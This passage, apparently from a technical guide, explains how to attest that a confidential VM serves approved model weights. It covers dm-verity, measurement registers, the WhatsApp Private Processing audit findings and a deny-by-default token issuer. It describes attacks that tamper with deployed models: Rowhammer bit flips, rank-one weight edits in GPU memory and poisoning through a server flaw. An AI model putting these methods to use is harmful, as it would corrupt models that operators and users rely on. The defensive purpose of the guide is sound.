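For the example, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Hashing at start-up | dm-verity |
|---|---|---|
| When the machine catches a bad byte | After hashing the files and before the server starts | When a program reads the block that contains it |
| Cost | About 70 seconds for a separate pass at 2 GB per second | 1.1 GB of disk space and a load up to about 80% longer |
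| Can the files change between check and use? | Yes, unless the loader hashes the copy it uses | No |
| Changes to the model server | None for a separate pass, but closing the gap requires a new loader | None |

dm-verity looks like the better choice for an operator who rents hardware, because the provider controls the disk. Start-up hashing is easier to add to an existing system, and it produces the model digest itself. The root hash is a different value, because it also depends on the layout of the disk image. The release team therefore has to build the image from files that match the signed manifest and record the root hash next to the model digest on the approved list.

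### Getting the digest into the evidence

A machine that checks its own weights still has to show the result to the verifier. Modelwrap does this through measured configuration, in which the hardware's launch measurement includes the expected hash. The verifier needs only one reference value for the software and weights together, but that value changes with every new model, and the operator must choose the model before the VM boots.

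A runtime measurement register allows a later choice. Intel TDX gives each confidential VM four of them. Software in the VM can't write a value of its choosing to a register, and can only extend it:

new value = SHA-384(old value joined to the digest)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the VM loads model A, then model B:

R₁ = SHA-384(0 joined to A)

R₂ = SHA-384(R₁ joined to B)

The VM sends the verifier a list of the digests it loaded, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the VM leaves B off the list, the verifier computes R₁, but the hardware has signed R₂. Software that later takes over the VM can't restore R₁, because that would require finding an input that SHA-384 hashes to R₁. TDX extends a register with 48 bytes at a time, so the loader must first hash the 32-byte model digest with SHA-384.

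AMD's reports have no such registers, but an operator can get similar ones by running a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most laptops.

The register records only what the software adds to it. KNOX sets new restrictions for each prompt on the system calls an agent may make, but Duddu and colleagues admit that the hardware's report cannot directly confirm that the VM installed these restrictions. Extending a register with each set of restrictions would fix this, but they leave that for future work.

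Report data, the 64 bytes that the workload fills itself, is available on both Intel and AMD. There's just enough room for one SHA-512 hash, so the workload can combine several values:

report data = SHA-512(nonce joined to public key joined to model digest)

The workload sends the three values along with the report, and the verifier recomputes the hash. KNOX uses the report data field to cover a whole run. It adds each step's record to a hash chain and puts the final hash in the field, along with a hash of the order in which the steps branched. A verifier that recomputes both can detect any missing, altered or reordered step. To avoid requesting a hardware signature each time, KNOX creates a signing key inside the TEE, has the hardware attest to the key once and signs later records with it. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the same technique reduced attestation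 overhead by a factor of up to about 24.

Linux also has a general-purpose integrity log, the Integrity Measurement Architecture. The kernel hashes files before programs use them, adds each hash to a log and extends a TPM register with it so that any edit to the log can be detected. An operator can use it with little new code, but the log may list thousands of files, and the verifier needs a reference value for each one that matters. It also has the gap described above, because the kernel hashes a file when a program opens it and a hostile disk can return different data later.

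All of these routes depend on the code that computed or enforced the digest. An attacker could rewrite the start-up program to load last month's weights but report the approved digest. The hardware would sign the report data, or extend a register with the value it received, without checking whether it was true. The evidence would be genuine and the digest would match. Only the launch measurement would differ, because the start-up program had changed. The verifier must therefore check the measurement as well as the digest, and should ignore the digest if the measurement is wrong.

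The measured software must also prevent anyone from replacing the checking code after boot. If the VM's image allows remote logins, anyone with the password can change the start-up program without changing the launch measurement. Tinfoil uses a stripped-down image with read-only disks and keeps temporary files in memory, so nothing in the image changes from one boot to the next.

The command that starts the model server needs the same protection, because dm-verity checks only data read from its own volume. A server that takes its model's name from an unmeasured setting could download different weights from the internet. In Tinfoil's system, the command is in the measured configuration file and names a folder that includes the root hash.

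### Changes after loading

dm-verity no longer checks the weights once they are in GPU memory, and a digest taken at start-up stays the same even if the model later changes.

Many model servers have built-in features that add an adapter while the server is running, or unload one model and load another when a request names it. The operator can turn these features off in the measured configuration. If the service needs them, the loader should accept only files from a verified volume and extend a register with each new file's digest before using the file. Writable storage is a poor place for adapters. For example, the attestation measurement doesn't cover the contents of Tinfoil's encrypted writable volumes, and the host can replace a volume with an older copy.

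An attacker who can reach a server's management interface can use the same features. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software (CVE-2026-65105) that let researchers reach Ollama, a program that runs models, and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. They used DNS rebinding, in which a web page tricks the visitor's browser into contacting a private service. Checking the original weight files would not necessarily have detected the change.

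Malicious code inside the server can edit the weights directly. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated this at the security company Stealthium with a Python module that rewrites weights in GPU memory. The module used rank-one model editing, which changes a layer's weights W as follows:

W′ = W + u vᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers, and their product is a full table the size of W. For a layer with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, 16,384 numbers are enough to change all 67 million weights. A well-chosen edit can change the answer to one question and leave most others the same, so ordinary tests may miss it. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security tools designed for the main processor miss the attack too. They have a commercial interest, since they sell a product that records which Python code started each GPU operation, but the attack clearly gets past any check on files.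 The best defence is to include every Python package in the measured image and to review those packages before approving the image.

An attacker can also tamper with a model through the hardware and software beneath the server. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers a report by the security firm Eclypsium. According to Eclypsium, host software, firmware, memory controllers and attached devices all control a running model's state, and the host machine is the easiest target. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) adds that Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how such a compromise could affect a model without traditional security controls detecting it. A confidential VM is meant to remove the easiest target by shutting out the host's operating system, but the operator still has to trust the processor and GPU firmware.

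### Attesting what enters the TEE

Some attacks on a running program start with a malicious input, such as a message too long for the memory set aside for it. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) proposes detecting them with External-Input Attestation, which measures the program's initial state and everything that enters the program afterwards.

In their AMD version, a small module runs inside the confidential VM with more privileges than the operating system. The module receives each input, hashes it and adds the hash to a chain:

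EIMᵢ = H(EIMᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new input and EIM stands for external-input measurement. The module copies the input to memory that the host can't change, and marks it as fresh, only after hashing it. The program rejects any input without this mark, so the host can't replay an old one. The user computes the same chain from a private copy of the inputs and compares the results. Because the module hashes each input before the program reads it, the chain includes even an input that takes over the program.

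The measured overhead was modest for small models. Inference overhead was 1.15 to 18.30% with LeNet-5 and 0.53 to 2.58% with AlexNet, two early image-recognition networks, and fell as the program handled more images at once. Training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a different TEE, Penglai, had an overhead of 0.47%.

The method would be far too slow for large weights. The AMD prototype needs 1.51 milliseconds to hash a 4 KB page, so feeding in the example's 34 million blocks would take more than 14 hours. The method seems better suited to prompts, but it works only if the verifier knows all the inputs, so a service with many customers would have to show the verifier every customer's messages. Huang and colleagues also assume that the processor keeps outsiders from writing to protected memory, so their method doesn't cover hardware faults.

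### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker can cause such faults deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this against model weights in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. It built on earlier research in which almost half of the weights were vulnerable and changing one bit of one weight cut a model's accuracy by up to 99%.

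Flipping one bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the common FP16 format, five of a number's 16 bits hold an exponent, and the highest of these is 0 for any number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all weights. Changing that bit to 1 usually multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The error then spreads through the rest of the calculation. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that a single flip in the GPUHammer experiments reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

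Attacks in 2026 went further and took over the whole computer. GDDRHammer and GeForge corrupt the tables the GPU uses to locate its data, giving the attacker access to the main processor's memory too. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that both work only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default. A third attack, published in April, works even with the IOMMU on.

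NVIDIA's main defense against Rowhammer had been error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped ones, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026). *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports an August attack that bypasses ECC on workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory and gains full control of the host. The University of Toronto researchers behind it cut the time needed from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개* (송, 2026).

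The example's service would run on a data-centre GPU, where the risk appears lower for now. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a Q&A page on GDDRHammer and GeForge, explains that the A100 and H100 have error correction built into their memory chips, which probably hides single bit flips. It warns that future attacks that flip several bits at once may get past this. A Rowhammer attacker also has to run code on the same GPU, so the operator should rent whole GPUs rather than share them with other customers. Regularly sending the model a fixed set of questions with known answers would reveal a collapse in accuracy like the one in the GPUHammer experiments, and restarting the server would load a clean copy of the weights.

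## Checking attestation evidence before trusting it

The serving machine can now put its model digest into a hardware-signed report. Before accepting the digest, the verifier must check the chip that signed the report, the software that supplied the digest and the connection that delivered the report, in that order, because the later checks rely on the earlier ones. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the evidence.

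Much of what outsiders know about how these checks go wrong comes from Private Processing, a WhatsApp service that uses AI for tasks such as summarising unread messages. It runs the models in TEEs so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can't read the messages. Each user's phone acts as the verifier and sends nothing to a server whose evidence fails the checks. Two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, audited the service in the first half of 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports Trail of Bits' audit, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised 20 October 2026) describes the current design.

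### The chip, its firmware and its settings

The verifier checks the certificate chain first. An AMD processor signs the report with a private key unique to the chip. AMD's root key signs a certificate for the product line, and the product line's key signs a certificate for the chip. Starting from a trusted copy of the root key, the verifier checks both certificates and then the report's signature. Without this check, an attacker could write a report on any computer and sign it with their own key.

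Evidence needs the hardware's signature even when it is sent over a secure connection. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, an IETF draft on remote attestation, criticises RFC 9334 for suggesting that a workload can send unsigned evidence over a protected connection. The criticism is fair because the connection shows who sent the evidence but not that the hardware produced it.

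The next check is AMD's revocation list, which can withdraw only a whole product line's certificate. A verifier that ignored the list would keep trusting a stolen product-line key, which could certify any number of fake chips. AMD has no revocation list for individual chips, although researchers with physical access have extracted a chip's key. Hess and colleagues point out that extracted keys are freely available online and that AMD still issues seven-year certificates for the chips they came from. Anyone with such a key can forge evidence for a machine that doesn't exist.

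To guard against stolen keys, the verifier can accept reports only from a list of permitted chips. It has to read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate, because someone with a stolen key can write any identity into the report. An operator who rents hardware would have to get the list from the cloud provider, so the list would help against outsiders but not against a dishonest provider.

AMD fixes security flaws by updating the firmware and the microcode, the processor's lowest-level code. The attestation report lists their versions, and the verifier requires a minimum version of each. But an attacker who has taken over old, flawed firmware can make it write the newest version numbers and a false launch measurement into the report. A verifier that checks only the report would accept both.

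AMD's certificate gives more reliable version numbers. The chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and the version numbers, and the certificate lists the versions the key belongs to. Firmware can compute the keys for its own version and older ones, but not newer ones. The verifier should therefore require the report and the certificate to list the same versions before comparing them with the minimum.

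The attestation report also contains the VM's launch settings. Debug mode has to be off, because it gives the host access that makes every other check pointless. Hess and colleagues recommend strict values for several other settings. One forbids a type of add-on memory device that could make physical attacks easier, and another turns off power readings that can leak secrets to the host. Meta replied that its kernel did not yet support most of these.

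### The software and its reference values

A genuine, fully patched chip will sign a report for any VM, including an attacker's. The verifier must therefore also check that the launch measurement matches the expected value, or an attacker's software could report the approved model digest.

Runtime registers let the verifier check what the VM loaded after boot. The verifier first confirms that the VM's list of loaded items matches the signed registers, then checks that every item on the list is approved, because a complete and accurate list can still include a malicious program. A verifier that skips the registers would miss an unapproved program or adapter loaded after an approved boot.

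Meta's design instead has software in the VM list these later items in a bundle and put the bundle's hash in the report data. Hess and colleagues warn that a malicious application that takes over the VM could produce reports with false measurements of itself. A register seems stronger here, because the application can't erase an entry that the VM made before starting it.

All these comparisons need reference values, and the verifier can get them in two ways. The first is exact matching, where the verifier keeps its own list of approved measurements and rejects everything else. At every update, the operator has to compute the new measurement, add it to the list before deployment, keep both values while machines switch over, and then remove the old one. Every updated machine fails verification if the operator forgets to add the new value, and an attacker can bring back the old software if the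 old value is never removed.

Exact matching works poorly for WhatsApp because the list would be inside the app on every phone, and a change to the app can take up to three months to reach users, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues. Meta therefore uses signed reference values. It submits the hash of each new software image to the internet company Cloudflare, which signs the hash and publishes it in a log. The server sends the signed hash with its evidence, and the phone needs only Cloudflare's public key to check the signature, so Meta can update the server software without changing the app.

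The convenience creates a risk, since the phone accepts anything that Meta has registered. Cloudflare's signature doesn't mean anyone has examined the software. Outside researchers are supposed to do that, but Hess and colleagues found they couldn't rebuild the images from public source code. Engineers had also compiled the bootloader, which starts the operating system, by hand. A single engineer could have weakened it unnoticed, and the new measurement would still have received a signature.

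Signed values also need checks of their own, and the auditors found three missing from WhatsApp's client:

- **Presence.** If the server sent no signed value, the client skipped the comparison and carried on. The check failed open, meaning that the client granted access when it couldn't complete the check.
- **Purpose.** The client ignored the field that names the log and the kind of software. A value from an unmonitored test log would have passed, and so would a TEE built for a different job.
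- **Age.** The client ignored the date, so an old image with known flaws would have passed indefinitely.

Meta has fixed all three. Its signed values for the base VM image now expire after some weeks, and those for a model expire after some months. Meta also publishes a list of revoked values every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. Short lifetimes limit the use of old software, but an expired value can lock out a good machine.

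Exact matching is the better choice for the running example. The operator has one verifier and a few approved measurements, so updating the list is quick, and removing a value takes effect at once. The release team should still sign the list, as it does for model digests.

### Freshness and the connection

The verifier then checks that the report contains the nonce it sent. Sardar explains that the nonce must come from outside the machine that produces the evidence, because a machine that picks its own nonce can prepare a report in advance and present it after its state has changed. The verifier should also accept each nonce only once and only for a short time.

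WhatsApp's client originally sent no nonce. An attacker who broke into one TEE, even briefly, could have copied its private key and report, then used them to run a fake server on ordinary hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* stresses how much this helps an attacker, because many attacks on TEEs need physical access or are unreliable, and succeeding once is much easier than succeeding for every connection. A nonce removes this advantage, but it doesn't stop an attacker from relaying a fresh report from another machine.

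The report data also has to contain a hash of the workload's public key, and the workload has to prove that it holds the matching private key. If the verifier checks the nonce but not the key, an attacker on the network could relay a genuine, fresh report while presenting their own public key. The verifier would approve that key, and the attacker could then decrypt anything another service encrypted to it and use any token tied to it.

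On WhatsApp, the server creates a new key pair for each connection request and puts the public key in a self-signed certificate. The server can sign the certificate itself because the key's hash is in the attestation report, which the hardware signs. The phone compares the key's hash with the one in the report before it sends any messages.

### Checking the GPU and matching it to the processor

The GPU has its own measurements and its own certificate chain, which leads to NVIDIA's root key. The verifier checks the chain and its revocation status, compares the firmware measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values and confirms that confidential mode is on. WhatsApp's VMs originally turned this mode on but didn't check any evidence from the GPU. Hess and colleagues describe how a malicious engineer could have exploited this gap with a device that posed as a protected GPU, recorded the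 data it received and passed it to a real GPU running in ordinary mode.

A dishonest host could combine a valid processor report from one machine with a valid GPU report from another, so two valid reports don't show that the processor and GPU are working together. Meta avoids this by having the VM check the GPU at boot and shut down if the check fails. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the VM, also sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU. The launch measurement covers the code that starts this process, so a phone that approves the measurement can trust that the VM checked its GPU.

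The example's verifier could also request evidence from the GPU. The VM would request a GPU report with the verifier's nonce and include a hash of that report in its own report data, which ties the GPU report to the VM's report for this exchange. The verifier still has to trust the VM's software to send evidence from the GPU the VM actually uses, so it has to check the launch measurement before the GPU evidence.

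Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that NVIDIA had not publicly documented how its GPU attestation works and that its software relied on NVIDIA's cloud service as the final verifier. Meta now fetches NVIDIA's reference values in advance, and the VM itself compares the attestation evidence against them. The VM also accepts only the GPU firmware versions that Meta has deployed.

Some weaknesses remain even if all the GPU evidence is valid. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the direct link between them, so an operator who splits a model across several GPUs has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine.

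### The model digest comes last

The verifier can rely on the model digest only after the preceding checks pass. It then compares the digest with the approved list for this service, because a machine running last month's weights could pass every other check. If the launch measurement fixes the weights' root hash, as in Tinfoil's system, the verifier has in effect already made this comparison, but it should still confirm that the release team hasn't withdrawn the model.

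Hess and colleagues found two flaws in how WhatsApp handled such digests. The VM checked its private files, such as model weights and prompts, against signed digests. When the auditors altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway because the start-up configuration ran the check first without requiring it to succeed. Meta made the check's success a requirement, and the auditors confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

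The digest also covered the files' contents but not their names:

digest = SHA-256(hash of file 1 joined to hash of file 2)

Someone could rename the files, keeping the contents in the same order, so that the server loaded a file it had previously ignored, and the digest would stay the same. Meta left this unresolved, arguing that its private files can't introduce code that escapes measurement. This only partly answers the objection, because the wrong prompt or weights can do harm without containing any code. The example's manifest avoids the problem by hashing each file's path along with its contents.

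### How the verifier comes to be trusted

An attacker who controls the verifier doesn't need to forge evidence. Sardar points out that the relying party always has to trust the verifier. In the example, the token issuer accepts any result the verifier has signed, so somebody must first give the issuer the verifier's public key.

A phone running WhatsApp gets its starting points for checking evidence from the app, which, according to Meta, contains AMD's root key, revocation lists, the minimum firmware versions, the permitted settings and the log provider's public key. Users therefore have to trust Meta's app and the app store that delivered it. In the example, the release team can install the verifier's public key on the issuer by hand and require two people to approve any change. The verifier should run on a machine that the serving machine's administrators don't control.

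The operator could also run the verifier inside a TEE and check the verifier's evidence before accepting its key. The TEE protects the verifier from its host, but somebody still has to choose the root keys and reference values for that check. The verifier also needs a reliable clock, since a host that can set the date can make expired values look current. Meta's servers now use a processor timer that the host can't change, and they set it from an authenticated time service at boot.

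More verifiers don't necessarily make a system safer. Sardar objects to a proposal to split verification among several verifiers, because compromising one would compromise the whole system. That is true if each verifier checks a different component. If two independent verifiers had to approve the same evidence, an attacker would have to fool both, but an outage at either would stop the service.

### What the auditors examined and what Meta changed

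Meta gave six Trail of Bits consultants access to source code, documentation and working machines from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They assumed the attackers might be Meta's own engineers with access to the servers. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware.

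Hess and colleagues list 28 findings, of which eight are high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. After checking Meta's changes in April and May, they counted 16 as resolved, four as partly resolved and eight as unresolved. None of the unresolved ones was of high or medium severity. The eight high-severity findings were:

| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The evidence had no nonce | Resolved: each report contains a random value from the phone |
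| The client took the patch level from the report alone | Resolved: it also checks the versions in AMD's certificate |
| The client accepted any AMD chip | Partly resolved: Meta records its chips and publishes hashes of their certificates |
| The VM loaded start-up settings after the measurement | Resolved: the VM restricts the settings it accepts |
| The measurement left out hardware description tables | Resolved: the measurement now covers their hash |
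| Outsiders could not rebuild the VM images | Partly resolved: Meta controls its builds more tightly, but outsiders can't fully reproduce them |
| The client ignored which log a signed value came from | Resolved: it accepts only named logs |
| The VMs did not check the GPU's evidence | Resolved: they check it before the main service starts |

An attacker could have exploited the start-up settings and the hardware tables without changing the launch measurement. The VM read a settings file from a host-supplied disk after the hardware had finished measuring. The file set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. Certain variables make Linux load extra code into a program, so anyone who could edit the file could have run code inside the TEE. The VM now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters containing only letters, digits, dots,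 underscores and dashes.

ACPI tables tell an operating system which devices the machine has. They can also contain small programs that the operating system runs during boot. The hypervisor supplies the tables, and the auditors showed that code in an extra table could write to the VM's memory. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now includes that hash.

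Trail of Bits concludes from these two cases that a TEE should either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as hostile. In the example, the release team should list everything the host passes to the VM, including disks, settings, device descriptions and the time, and decide which to do for each item.

Three of the four medium findings would have helped Meta single out individual users, and the fourth concerned hardware ports the VM didn't need. One of the findings Meta left open was that an observer could learn something from the length of an encrypted answer.

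NCC Group's review took 115 person-days. Bakos Lang and colleagues list 21 findings, of which three are medium severity, 14 low and four informational. By the end of the review, Meta had fixed 16 and accepted the risk of four, but one remained unfixed. One medium finding was that the hypervisor could attach network cards to the VM, which would turn them on automatically and could then leak private data through them. The VM now blocks them.

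The two firms often disagreed about how serious the same flaw was. Trail of Bits rated the patch-level mistake high, while NCC Group rated it low. Trail of Bits rated signed values that never expired as informational, while NCC Group rated them medium. They differed partly because NCC Group combines impact and difficulty in one score, and Trail of Bits lists them separately. NCC Group's list also omits the ACPI tables and the missing GPU check, perhaps because Meta was already fixing them. An operator who relied on one audit, or fixed only the highest-rated findings, could easily miss something important.

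The October 2026 version of Meta's white paper still describes the main repairs. The phone checks the nonce, the public key, the certificate chain, the minimum firmware versions, the launch settings and the signed reference values, and it rejects revoked ones. The bootloader still checks the ACPI tables. This is Meta's own account, and both audits predate it by more than a year, so they don't cover later changes to the code.

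### A worked refusal

Suppose the example's machine has an AMD processor and uses a virtual TPM for its runtime registers. It asks the verifier for a nonce and sends back its evidence. With invented values, the appraisal might look like this:

| Check | Evidence | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Leads to AMD's root key | Leads to AMD's root key | Pass |
| Revocation | Certificates not revoked, chip 3f9a… | Not revoked, chip on the permitted list | Pass |
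| Firmware patch level | 23 in the report, 20 in the certificate | Same in both, and at least 22 | **Fail** |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Pass |
| Launch measurement | 7be4…19d0 | 7be4…19d0 | Pass |
| Runtime registers | Match the list of loaded items | Match, with every item approved | Pass |
| Nonce | 52c8…e6f3 | 52c8…e6f3 | Pass |
| Public key | Hash matches the report data | Hash matches the report data | Pass |
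| GPU | Genuine, confidential mode on, hash in report data | Same | Pass |
| Model digest | c60d…8b21 | c60d…8b21 | Pass |

The verifier rejects the machine even though the model digest is correct. Compromised firmware could have written the report, including the launch measurement and the report data, so the matches further down the table prove very little.

The report lists level 23, but its signature is valid against the certificate for level 20, so the key for level 20 signed it. Uncompromised firmware would sign a level 23 report with the key for level 23. An outdated copy of the certificate would not explain the mismatch, because the signature from uncompromised firmware would fail against the level 20 certificate. The verifier signs a result that names the failed check, and the token issuer gives the machine no token.

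## Designing a token issuer that refuses unattested workloads

The verifier can now distinguish a machine running the approved weights from one that isn't, but this protects the customer records only if the token issuer refuses tokens to machines that fail the check. The issuer also has to make each token work only for the machine that passed, and the operator has to block every other way to reach the records.

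### Issuing a token step by step

The example uses the background-check model, so the evidence reaches the verifier through the issuer.

1. The issuer gets a nonce from the verifier and sends it to the workload.
2. The workload creates a key pair inside the TEE. The private key never leaves the TEE's protected memory.
3. The workload requests a hardware report with this value in the report data: SHA-512(nonce joined to public key). It can join other values to the hash too, such as a digest of the GPU's report.
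4. The workload sends the issuer its evidence and public key, and signs the request with the private key.
5. The issuer checks the signature and forwards the evidence and public key. The verifier makes all its checks, from the chip to the model digest, and returns a signed attestation result.
6. The issuer applies its policy. If the request passes, the issuer signs a token containing the workload's name, a hash of the public key, the one service that should accept the token (its audience) and an expiry time.
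7. The workload sends the token to the records service and proves that it holds the private key.

To detect key substitution, the issuer needs to compare the public key in the attestation evidence with the key used to sign the request. Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*, use the name "key substitution" for an attack that sends genuine evidence for a key inside a TEE with a request signed by a key from an ordinary computer. They advise comparing the keys' mathematical values instead of their encoded bytes, because two programs can encode the same key differently, and a byte comparison would then reject a genuine workload.

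They also criticise the use of a hash in the report data. An AMD processor signs whatever 64 bytes the VM supplies, so a program in the TEE that forwarded outside requests could get a genuine report for an outsider's key. In their format, the attestation key signs the workload's public key directly, along with claims such as whether anyone can export the private key. AMD's report has no field for such claims, so the example must rely on its measured software. Only the program that creates the key should be able to request reports, and it should never accept a key from elsewhere. The release team can check both before it approves the launch measurement.

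Omitting any one link weakens the arrangement:

| Omitted link | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Someone who once copied a private key and its report out of a TEE can keep requesting tokens |
| Public key in the report data | An attacker can send genuine evidence with a key from an ordinary computer |
| Signature on the token request | Anyone relaying the workload's evidence can collect tokens in its name, but can't use them without the private key |
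| Verifier's appraisal | A machine running any weights gets a token |
| Issuer's policy | A test model whose evidence is valid can read real customer records |
| Audience | A compromised service that receives the token can try it on other services |
| Expiry | A machine keeps its access after the team withdraws its model |
| Proof at the records service | A stolen token works from any computer |

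Operators seem most likely to omit the last link, because another team may run the records service and everything appears to work without the proof.

### Proving possession of the key

The workload can prove that it holds the key by signing a message or through the encrypted connection itself. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9449) defines the signed message. For every request, the workload signs a new proof containing its public key, the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The records service checks the signature and checks that the method and address match the request it received. It also checks that the token contains the hash of the proof's public key. Because the proof includes the token's hash, an attacker can't reuse a captured proof with another token.

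The records service should accept each proof only once and only for seconds or minutes after its creation. Even so, an attacker who briefly controls the workload could sign proofs with future dates, steal them along with the token, and use them until the token expires. The records service can prevent this by issuing unpredictable nonces and requiring a recent one in each proof.

The other method is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, the issuer puts a hash of the workload's certificate in the token, and the records service rejects the token on a connection that uses any other certificate. The workload can sign its own certificate, since the connection proves that it holds the key, but the issuer must check that the certificate contains the attested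 public key. If a workload connects to the issuer without a certificate, the standard lets the issuer return either an error or an unbound token, but here it should always return an error.

Mutual TLS is probably the better choice when the workload connects directly to the records service. It protects the whole message, whereas a DPoP proof doesn't cover the request's body. But many services sit behind a load balancer that ends the encrypted connection and opens another. The load balancer then has to pass on the certificate's details securely, and the IETF standard doesn't specify how. The records service in this example is behind a load balancer, so it uses DPoP.

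A service can easily be left accepting key-bound tokens as ordinary bearer tokens by mistake. Fett and colleagues require a service that accepts both kinds to reject a key-bound token presented as a bearer token. A service that predates DPoP would probably accept it, because services following the JSON Web Token standard ignore claims they don't recognise. Adding a key to the token therefore gives no protection until the records service checks the key.

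For records services that are too old or too tightly controlled to change, *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026) suggests a short-lived bearer token encrypted to a key inside the TEE. This stops the host from reading the token during delivery, but anyone who copies the decrypted token can use it. A proxy that checks proofs seems safer, provided it is the only way to reach the records service.

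Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS stops an attacker who is running code inside the TEE. Even if the attacker can't export the private key, they can use it to sign requests as long as they control the workload.

### A policy that denies by default

The issuer's policy should have one path to a token and refuse in every other case:

```
function decide(request):
    try:
        require valid_signature(request, request.public_key)
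        result = verifier.appraise(request.evidence, request.public_key)
        require valid_signature(result, VERIFIER_KEY)
        for claim in REQUIRED_CLAIMS:
            require claim in result
        require use_once(result.nonce)
        require result.public_key   == request.public_key
        require result.tee_type     in {"amd-sev-snp"}
        require result.debug        == false
        require result.gpu_mode     == "confidential"
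        require result.model_status == "approved"
        require request.audience    in GRANTS[result.workload]
        return sign_token(result, request.audience, minutes=60)
    on any failure, error or timeout:
        return REFUSE
```

Each `require` jumps to the final refusal unless its condition is true. `use_once` accepts a nonce only if the issuer sent it within the last minute and hasn't accepted it before. A missing claim fails in the loop, and an unknown TEE type fails because it isn't in the permitted set. A verifier error jumps straight to the final refusal.

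The conditions describe what must be true because a rule such as "refuse if debug mode is on" lets a request through when the debug claim is missing. *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Liu, Zhu and Jin, 2026) has a similar gap. It proposes putting measurements in the token so that the receiving service can check them too, but the service performs no attestation check if the claim that the workload runs in an attestable environment is false or absent. An operator who adopted this format would need an extra rule to reject such tokens. The proposal also leaves it to the issuer to check that the workload's key belongs to the TEE, so the issuer's policy still matters even when the records service sees the measurements.

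If a token contains an unknown measurement type, the receiving service may either reject the token or fetch the full evidence. Rejection is better in the example because the operator knows what hardware it rents and can test a new type before adding it.

The issuer must require claims about the GPU as well as the processor. The IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), for example, is a draft format for a single attestation result covering an Intel confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs. The issuer should refuse a token if the result covers only the processor.

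The issuer takes the workload's name from the verifier's result, never from the request. A program on the cloud provider's host may submit the request for the VM, and the issuer may want to authenticate that program. However, Novak and colleagues forbid using its identity to choose the workload's credential. Otherwise, a malicious administrator could request the customer service model's token for a different VM.

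`GRANTS` lists which services each workload may call. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) warns that an attacker who can change the policies or reference values defeats the whole process. The operator should therefore require two people to approve changes to `GRANTS`, as it does for the list of approved digests. If the issuer can't load `GRANTS`, the lookup fails and the request gets no token.

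### An accepted request and a refused one

Suppose two machines ask for access to customer records at 9:00. They run the same measured software, but the second has loaded last month's weights, which the release team has withdrawn. With invented values, the verifier's results contain these claims:

| Claim | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| TEE type | amd-sev-snp | amd-sev-snp |
| Debug mode | false | false |
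| Launch measurement | 7be4…19d0 | 7be4…19d0 |
| GPU mode | confidential | confidential |
| Nonce | 2f70…b93e | 0b9d…c412 |
| Hash of public key | a83c…50f1 | d21e…77b9 |
| Workload | support-assistant | support-assistant |
| Model digest | c60d…8b21 | 91af…4e07 |
| Model status | approved | **withdrawn** |
| Issuer's decision | Token for 60 minutes | **Refused** |

The first machine gets a token with these claims, signed by the issuer:

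```
{
  "iss": "operator-token-issuer",
  "sub": "support-assistant",
  "aud": "customer-records",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "jti": "b5e2…9c06",
  "model_digest": "c60d…8b21",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "a83c…50f1" }
}
```

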